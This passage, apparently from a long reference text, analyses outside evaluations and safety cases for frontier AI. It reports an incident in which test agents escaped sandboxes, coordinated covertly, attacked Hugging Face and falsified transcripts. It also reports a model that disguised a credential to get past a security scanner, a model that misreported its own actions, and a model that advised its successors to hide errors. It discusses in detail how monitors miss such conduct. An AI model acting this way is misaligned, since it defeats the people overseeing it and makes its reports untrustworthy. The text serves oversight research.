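Cotra proposes that outside evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and recognise a careless or overly friendly evaluation. She accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants readers to rely on evaluators' judgement as little as possible. The Frontier Risk Report only partly meets this standard, because readers must trust METR's judgement about which missing evidence mattered.

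METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Its staff had already contributed to one such standard, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Terms still differed between engagements. In a pilot review at OpenAI that summer, METR and another evaluator could not independently disclose the company's redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR could say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Until terms are uniform, a report may lack redaction notices either because the company removed nothing important or because the evaluator could not disclose the removal.

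### How quickly the findings aged

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, so its findings were nine weeks old when METR published them. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months, and it tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

By November, the agents' abilities had improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. This is a particular problem for METR's conclusion, because its upper limit on the danger depended on showing what agents could not do. If tests can no longer establish such limits, a second assessment will have to rely more on motive and safeguards, and METR will need to test safeguards directly at more than one company.

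## The Hugging Face investigation and the volume of agent records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated test environments, worked together through an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Later that summer, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done and why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. METR had a few dozen reports of misbehaving agents for its assessment of four companies, but the records of this single incident were too long for anyone to read.

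Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

### How long reading everything would take

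If one person spent a minute on each of 70,000 messages and files, the review would take about 1,167 hours, or 146 eight-hour days. Three people sharing the work would need about 49 days. In six days, they would get through about 12% of it.

The message board was the smaller part of the record. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

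A bigger team would have helped less than you might expect from these figures, because the parts of the record were hard to judge separately. Agents wrote to each other in abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding events. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If a hundred readers had each been given different messages, they could all have made the same mistake.

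### What people read and what AI agents read

Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model went through the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from one to five. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions.

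The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of the transcripts. The AI agents had picked out most of these parts, OpenAI staff had pointed out some, and the investigators chose others at random. The investigators also talked to nine OpenAI researchers to learn how the company had assembled the data and how its staff interpreted the agents' behaviour.

This method also gave the investigators more to read. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and buried the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

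### Did the investigators have the whole record?

At first, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators could not tell from these what the search had missed. On their second visit, they took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the author of each one among the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent could identify who had written only three of those.

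OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time, OpenAI had simply searched for any agent in the tests that had used the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 random messages. Their AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the author of six more. From this and a separate estimate of lost data, they concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

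This was probably the most valuable check in the investigation, and it took little effort. A random sample of 100 can reveal a large gap in a record of any size, though it can easily miss rare events. The larger set also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

The check would have achieved much less without OpenAI's cooperation. After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI initially chose to have them continue with the existing data because collecting more would take too long. If it had not reversed that decision, the published account would have covered less than a third of the relevant activity.

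### How accurate was the AI analysis?

In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt described the AI agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expected that they had missed other errors. METR had seen similar weaknesses in earlier work.

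Several of their checks give a more exact idea of what the AI agents could do:

| Task | What the check found |
|---|---|
| Estimate when each action took place | Half of about 139,000 test estimates were within 12 seconds, but a few were wrong by hours |
| Find the authors of 15 messages about the attack | The AI agent found 3, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found 6 |
| Find agents that considered alerting a person | Of 10 reported cases, only 3 to 6 were real |
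| Find transcripts that agents had falsified | It found 96 but missed some, including one by the agent that started the main message board |

The AI agents did best when a question had an exact answer that someone could check. They could estimate times well because many transcripts contained occasional clock readings, so the investigators could test the method by hiding a reading and seeing how closely it was predicted. They needed estimates only because the transcripts did not show when each action took place, and a developer that recorded this would spare reviewers the work. Persistence also mattered. For the second tracing test, the investigators told the AI agent to search exhaustively and try again if it failed.

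Judging behaviour was harder. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the summarising agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

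They give no overall error rate for the searches for particular behaviours. To calculate one, people would have to read a random sample of passages, including passages where the model had found nothing, and compare their judgements with the model's.

### Which conclusions can the method support?

Counts are the strongest results, especially when a simple program produced them. A program can identify messages by fixed patterns in their text, and anyone with the same data can repeat the count. The count still depends on what the program treats as a message. A different method, which started from the transcripts, counted about 110,000 messages, probably because it included many that agents tried and failed to post.

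The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of which agents took part, but only a very large error would overturn the finding that hundreds did. Some smaller counts are unreliable. For example, the investigators list 351 messages of one type but expect most of them to be false positives.

The method can also document individual episodes, because one transcript may be enough to show that something happened. In one episode, an agent had access to someone else's email account and asked on the message board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. The first agent seems to have dropped the idea. The investigators quote both agents' reasoning, so the account does not depend only on an AI summary.

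An episode does not show how common a behaviour was, and the AI agents had usually chosen which episodes people saw. The investigators added some episodes after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer open the transcripts. In one of these, other agents pressed an agent to ruin its own test so that the group could learn something. Its reasoning suggests that it agreed, but the investigators could not confirm that it ruined the test. Readers of the published report can check even less, because OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest.

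Conclusions about motives are weaker. The investigators concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer (the program that marked their tests) worked, and less to steal the answers. They relied on an AI agent that analysed 100 of the agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' work in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

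The transcripts strongly support the broader claim that the agents were trying to pass their tests, since the agents discussed this constantly. The ranking of the two motives could easily change with a different model or different instructions. OpenAI's technical report instead emphasizes that the agents expected Hugging Face to host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Both accounts also assume that an agent's written reasoning shows why it acted.

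Claims that something did not happen are the hardest to support. The investigators found no agent that tried to warn a human about the attack, which is fairly believable because a successful warning would also have left a trace with the person who received it. Their finding that no agent managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript is much weaker, because a successful rewrite would have removed the evidence that it happened.

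Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had managed such a rewrite, less successful attempts would probably have shown up too, and the team saw only small, obvious falsifications. This argument is sensible, but it depends on the team's searches, and their first search for deception missed the falsified transcripts altogether. The investigators also could not rule out that agents had changed messages on the message board, though they thought this unlikely. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July.

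### Do the other reports confirm the findings?

Two other accounts appeared within a day of the investigators' report, but neither is a second independent check. Greenblatt (2026) summarized the same investigation under the same title on Redwood Research's website. OpenAI's technical report drew partly on the investigators' work. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was helping OpenAI's lawyers with the response.

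Hugging Face held a record that OpenAI did not control. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the break-in before anyone had publicly identified the model responsible. When OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. This match is good evidence that both companies were investigating the same attack, but it cannot show what the agents wrote to each other or why they joined.

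OpenAI's account also covers events the outside investigators hardly examined. The company's agents were leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team saw one doing so late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an improvised message board used by agents in the same kind of hacking test. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

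These warnings suggest that the volume of records may not have been the main problem. Some OpenAI staff had seen well before the attack that agents were communicating without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of this in early July, and reading the records faster would not have fixed that. The outside investigators could not judge how OpenAI handled the warnings because they had agreed to answer seven questions about the agents, and the company's safeguards and response were out of scope.

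### AI reviewers also need checking

Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI, and the reading times above support this. Three people working by hand would have had to rely on a few transcripts that might not have been typical. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the result is "not exactly a complete study". The investigators acknowledge that it is incomplete, but a study without AI would have been far less complete.

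The choice of model is a bigger worry because GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators relied on for analysis, also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. If it had left out the worst passages, people who mostly read its selections would have had little chance of finding them.

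Reviewers could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat the most important searches, although models trained in similar ways may miss the same things. They could also plant known misbehaviour in some transcripts and measure how much of it the AI finds, but this has the same limit as the 200 planted actions in the earlier coding example. To find misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant, people would still have to read some of the passages where the AI reported nothing.

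## OpenAI's safety cases for training and staged deployment

Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had seen a model pass its tests and then misbehave on longer tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then let some staff use it again.

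OpenAI's later plan for frontier models follows the same pattern, with gates between research, internal use and release. An outside reviewer therefore has several short-lived decisions to check instead of one plan that must remain valid for years.

### What the short tests missed

When the new model met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one case, the user told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task instructions asked for public posting. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on a public website. In another case, a security scanner blocked it from retrieving other systems' private solutions, so it disguised the login credential that the scanner had recognised and openly explained that this was to get past the scanner.

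A thousand half-hour tests would not have revealed the escape from the sandbox, because the model needed an hour to manage it. Short tests also say little about failures that can happen at any time. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of doing something harmful in each hour of work. Testers who ran 300 one-hour tests would have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a single 100-hour run would have about a 10% chance of at least one harmful action. (These figures are invented.)

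That calculation assumes that the hundredth hour is no riskier than the first, which is probably too optimistic. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A long run also gives a model time to combine steps that each look acceptable into a sequence that is unacceptable, which a safeguard that approves or blocks one action at a time can miss.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

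To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which failed only because it timed out. The low-severity rating fairly describes the result, but a reviewer predicting the model's behaviour would care more about the attempt. The replay also provides little evidence about new kinds of failure, since OpenAI chose situations it already knew about.

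### How the stages work

In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out three safeguards: monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and security measures that limit what a model can reach. In November, OpenAI explained how much it relies on each safeguard at each stage of training and deployment.

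| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it | A sandbox with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI employees, for practical work | The wider internet, Slack, company code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Whatever the product allows, which may include a user's own computer | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

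The balance shifts because a tightly contained model isn't very useful. An employee who wants help with the company's code has to let the model see it, and the sandbox then protects less. During research, OpenAI can argue that a badly behaved model could not get out. By release, its safety argument depends more on the model behaving well, and Buhl and colleagues did not consider that kind of argument well established in 2024. OpenAI therefore depends most on the evidence at the stage where it is hardest to obtain.

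Containment is easier to test. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These attacks can reveal gaps but cannot show that none remain. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under stricter security requirements, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

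The speed of monitoring matters at every stage. OpenAI said in August that it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing worrying activity. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were otherwise expected to pause the work. A serious breach could therefore continue for about an hour, which is how long the earlier model took to find a way out of its sandbox. By November, OpenAI had a control that could stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. This shortens the last step, but a person or an automated system must still notice the problem and give the command.

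OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. A company under pressure to cut costs might monitor less, so a reviewer should check how much of the work the monitors cover at each gate, not just whether they exist.

### What a safety case for training must cover

OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September for documenting the safety of training runs. The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

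The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes several requirements. Staff and AI agents should check the training data for tasks that reward cheating. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set the levels of test recognition that block further progress. The automated graders that score a model during training should not have access to its written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to make that reasoning look innocent. Developers should also store transcripts so that no person or agent can alter them. Such storage would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who found falsified transcripts.

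According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the operational part includes written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. These resemble a counter-case written by insiders. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must all approve the run. The guidelines also call for audits, the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model, and an account of the residual risk.

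All three approvers are senior managers at OpenAI. A Head of Safety who can block a run is a real check, but an outsider would want to know what happens when the three disagree. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval does not rest with one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which would include the command that timed out.

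He doubts that following the whole list would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because he worries that a list covers only the risks somebody thought to include. This worry has some support, because the DeepMind reviewers found routes to harm that were missing from the developer's argument.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. For release decisions, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The November plan says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the judgements made at each stage. An outsider cannot tell from that wording which stages always involve the group and which involve it only if someone decides to consult it.

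### GPT-6 Astra at each gate

GPT-6 Astra was already nearly ready for release when OpenAI published the September guidelines, so its gates followed the older framework. It is still the best-documented example of a model moving through the stages.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the framework, a model at that level needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's tool use and kept many training and testing jobs paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. The company had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back a larger run, meant for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

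OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating. A model qualifies as Critical if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without a person's help. OpenAI considered both the risk that someone might misuse the model and the risk that the model might attack systems without permission. It concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

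| Gate | What OpenAI reported | What an outsider could verify from public documents |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing training | It restarted the large run once new requirements were in place | The date and the general requirements, but not the evidence that the run met them |
| Internal use | Monitors covered all of Astra's work with tools from 7 August | That the rule existed, but not how much the monitors missed |
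| Release | Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | How the two published figures compare, and how the released model responds, but not the results on OpenAI's private tests |

In one test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

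Finding no misbehavior is stronger evidence when more tests are run. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 tests, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%. Both limits apply only to situations like the ones tested.

Astra might also have recognised the traps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might fear, and those that scored better on the tests still tended to behave better in real use. This makes the claim that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol more believable than any exact rate of misbehaviour. A safety case needs more than that comparison, because a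 better-behaved model can still pose a greater risk if it is far more capable.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a gate that held

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after its predecessor, but shelved the release in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in internal tests, did not always report its actions accurately, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

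By OpenAI's account, its pre-release check worked, because the evidence arrived before release and changed the decision. The Nimrod's reviewers, by contrast, approved a safety case that they had not read. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI did not release the model in October, but they have to trust the company about the reason. Jain's public explanation does not give a score that the model needed to reach, so outsiders could not tell whether the next model meets the same standard.

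The decision was also a fairly easy test of the gate, because commercial and safety reasons both supported it. A model that misreports its work is a worse product, and thezvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that failed only on a rare, dangerous behaviour. The pauses in training are somewhat better evidence that OpenAI will make sacrifices for safety, because they delayed work the company wanted to continue.

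After shelving the release, OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Jain said that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A higher bar for release makes sense if the concern is misuse, because some members of the public want to do harm. But a model used inside OpenAI may have access to company code and internal systems, so a lower bar for internal use would be harder to defend if the concern is sabotage.

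### Safety cases that change with the model

Staging limits how long each approval must last, but a model can change between approvals. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues noted that other industries typically write a safety case before a system enters service and seldom update it, partly because updating is slow and expensive. They proposed software that links the claims in a safety case to current information about the system and helps staff find the claims that a change affects. The idea came partly from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars that recommends tracking measurable indicators of whether each claim still holds.

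In the coding model example from the start of this reference, the safety case claims that a monitor catches at least 95% of harmful actions. An indicator for that claim could be the share of 200 newly planted harmful actions that the monitor catches each week. A trigger is an event that starts a new review, such as a weekly result below 95% or a decision to retrain the model. Under an expiry condition, approval lapses until someone renews it. This might happen after six months, or as soon as engineers let the model work for more than two hours without a check.

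The right threshold for the trigger is hard to choose. Even if the monitor really catches 97% of harmful actions, chance alone would push the weekly result below 95% about once in six months. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore alarms. A lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to reveal a real decline.

OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour as training proceeds, and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Flags might become less frequent because the model is behaving better, or because it has become better at avoiding the monitors, which OpenAI acknowledges can miss misbehaviour. The company also uses AI agents to search for new failures, and plans to make this search a core source of evidence for its safety cases. The search should help to show why flags have become less frequent.

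OpenAI has adopted some of the other parts of a dynamic safety case. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, for some risks, internal ones. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must revise a report sooner if further training changes the model's abilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk. These triggers matter more than the six-month deadline because OpenAI had planned to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month.

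In December, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all companies in the industry have to show their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. For the first level, OpenAI suggested judging whether people can still monitor the model effectively. The company would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. A developer could therefore cross a level without anyone outside being able to tell.

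### Smaller decisions, but more of them

Staged deployment lets a reviewer answer an easier question: whether a few hundred employees can safely use a model for the next month, rather than how it will behave for years among millions of users. The reviewer also has more recent evidence. OpenAI found the long-running model's failures because it had limited and monitored the model's use, and it could then add those failures to its tests before giving more people access.

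Staged deployment works only if failures are small when they first appear. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that the long-running model had published, but other people had already seen them and used them in their own work. That did no serious harm, but a leaked password or copy of the model could be just as hard to take back and do more damage. Staging also gives little protection against a model that deliberately behaves well until it gets more access, because it would pass the checks at every earlier stage.

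The number of reviews is also a problem. If a company produced one new model a month and took each through three gates, with a review at each, it would need 36 reviews a year. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At that rate, 36 reviews would keep about 12 people working full-time all year. If one person did each review alone, it would take about four months, and the company would produce four more models in that time.

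Reviewers could save time by checking shared parts, such as the monitor and the sandbox, once and then reviewing only what has changed. But an unchanged part may not work with a new model. A sandbox that contained one model may not contain a more capable one, and OpenAI warns that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Before reusing an old finding, a reviewer would have to check which assumptions about the model's abilities it depended on.

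Some problems can also carry over from one gate to the next. Suppose that during training, graders accidentally reward a model for leaving bad intentions out of its written reasoning. The reviewers of the training run might accept this because the sandbox is strong. Reviewers of internal use might then approve the model because a monitor reads its reasoning, without knowing that training has made the reasoning less reliable. Each decision would look sensible to the people who made it, so the safety case for each gate should list the assumptions it takes from the previous one, and someone should be responsible for checking them across all the stages.

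OpenAI's board committee could do this because it oversees the decisions, but its members would need far more detail than a summary of each approval. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company describes the work of its new outside assessors as "complementing our safety cases". Their initial assessments cover training and internal use, so the assessors could check whether assumptions made at the first gate still hold at the second, but they would not follow a model through to release.

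## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as an employee, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements to host embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Embedded assessors are outside reviewers who work inside a company for a period with agreed access to its systems and staff. OpenAI's assessors come from METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates how models behave; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

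Apollo had argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Such testing comes too late to catch harm inside the company and does not cover the company's monitors and procedures. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

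### The four agreements

The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo's announcement, and OpenAI's terms as thezvi and ITPro report them. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | Question | Extent | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request |
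| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did tests and monitors miss? | One training run in the first phase | Samples of the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI says reports will follow |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | One report on released models only, with redactions at OpenAI's request |
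| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Researchers working at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

Like METR, Transluce is taking no payment for its work, though OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. In thezvi's view, Goodfire's role is closer to contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, so its work is more support for safety engineering than a check on the company.

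Business ties would be a greater concern if Accenture, the consulting firm, assessed Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership in which Accenture would build a practice around Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. An Accenture assessor would be judging the safety of a product that colleagues were helping clients adopt. Anthropic's policy requires external reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company, and there is no obvious reason to hold embedded assessors to a lower standard. Accenture could supply far more people than METR or Apollo, which would help with frequent reviews, but the conflict of interest would remain.

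### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment starts with one broad worry, that a model might subvert the safeguards meant to align or control it or its successors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo divided this worry into four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. OpenAI's announcement words them as follows:

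1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence. Apollo will assess the claims in two stages, publishing one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

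To judge the first claim, assessors need to see which behaviour earned rewards during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will provide code, datasets and training results, including the rewards and the available reasoning. Apollo can search these for cases where a model earned a high reward by deceiving a grader or getting around a check. It can also question several checkpoints to see whether a bad tendency grew during training. In one worrying case that OpenAI has already found, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

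The first claim could fail even if nobody at OpenAI meant to reward bad behaviour. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes earlier joint research with OpenAI on what models learn to aim for. As reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what users asked for or what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted.

The second claim depends on the quality of the tests. Finding no subversion means little if the tests could not have exposed a subversive model, or if the model recognised them. Apollo therefore needs both OpenAI's results and the freedom to run its own tests. A useful check would be to train a model to subvert its developers and measure how often the same tests detect it.

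For the third claim, Apollo would need a nearly complete record of how models behaved inside OpenAI. Suppose employees ran a million sessions and a model attempted subversion in one of them. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would have a 1% chance of including it. In the first stage, OpenAI will show Apollo behaviour that its monitors flagged. To support a claim that no model attempted subversion, Apollo would also have to search the unflagged sessions and check whether any sessions were missing from the record, as most were at first in the Hugging Face investigation.

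The fourth claim holds only if a model has to write down its plans to carry them out and a reader can recognise what those plans mean. Assessors can study the first condition by measuring what models can do without written reasoning, and by checking whether training discouraged models from writing down bad intentions. They could test the second by planting subversive reasoning in ordinary transcripts and counting how often the monitors notice it.

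The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence, because some attempts may look like honest mistakes. The second claim also depends on the fourth, since a model could work out that it is being tested and never write this down. Apollo would benefit from studying detectability early, even though it will report on it last.

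Two of the claims also became weaker between Apollo's October proposal and OpenAI's November announcement. The second claim was originally that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion. In November it was only that tests do not elicit subversion, which leaves open what the model might do elsewhere. The fourth claim changed from reasoning that "would be detected" to reasoning that "would be detectable". A monitor could be able to detect a subversive plan but miss it because nobody had connected the monitor to that part of the company. OpenAI says separately that Apollo will assess whether its safeguards would detect covert subversion, so the assessors may still test the stronger version of the fourth claim.

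Apollo's question covers one danger that METR's report on rogue deployments left out, which is that a model could quietly loosen a safety test for its successor. It does not cover misuse by people or harm that a model causes by accident. Even if all four claims held, OpenAI would need other arguments to show that a model was safe to use or release.

### What Apollo can see and publish

OpenAI will limit Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions. Apollo may explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers will know when evidence is missing, though they may not be able to tell whether it would have changed their minds.

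The rules on talking to employees are tighter. OpenAI chooses which staff may speak to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so.

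An attestation makes a casual remark more useful as evidence because the company stands behind it. The procedure works badly for an employee who wants to report something managers would prefer to hide, since the assessors would have to go to the company first. Besides the right to hold private conversations, assessors need time to find the right people and persuade them to talk. METR had that right when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, but it interviewed only one person.

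### Transluce and the tests behind the safety case

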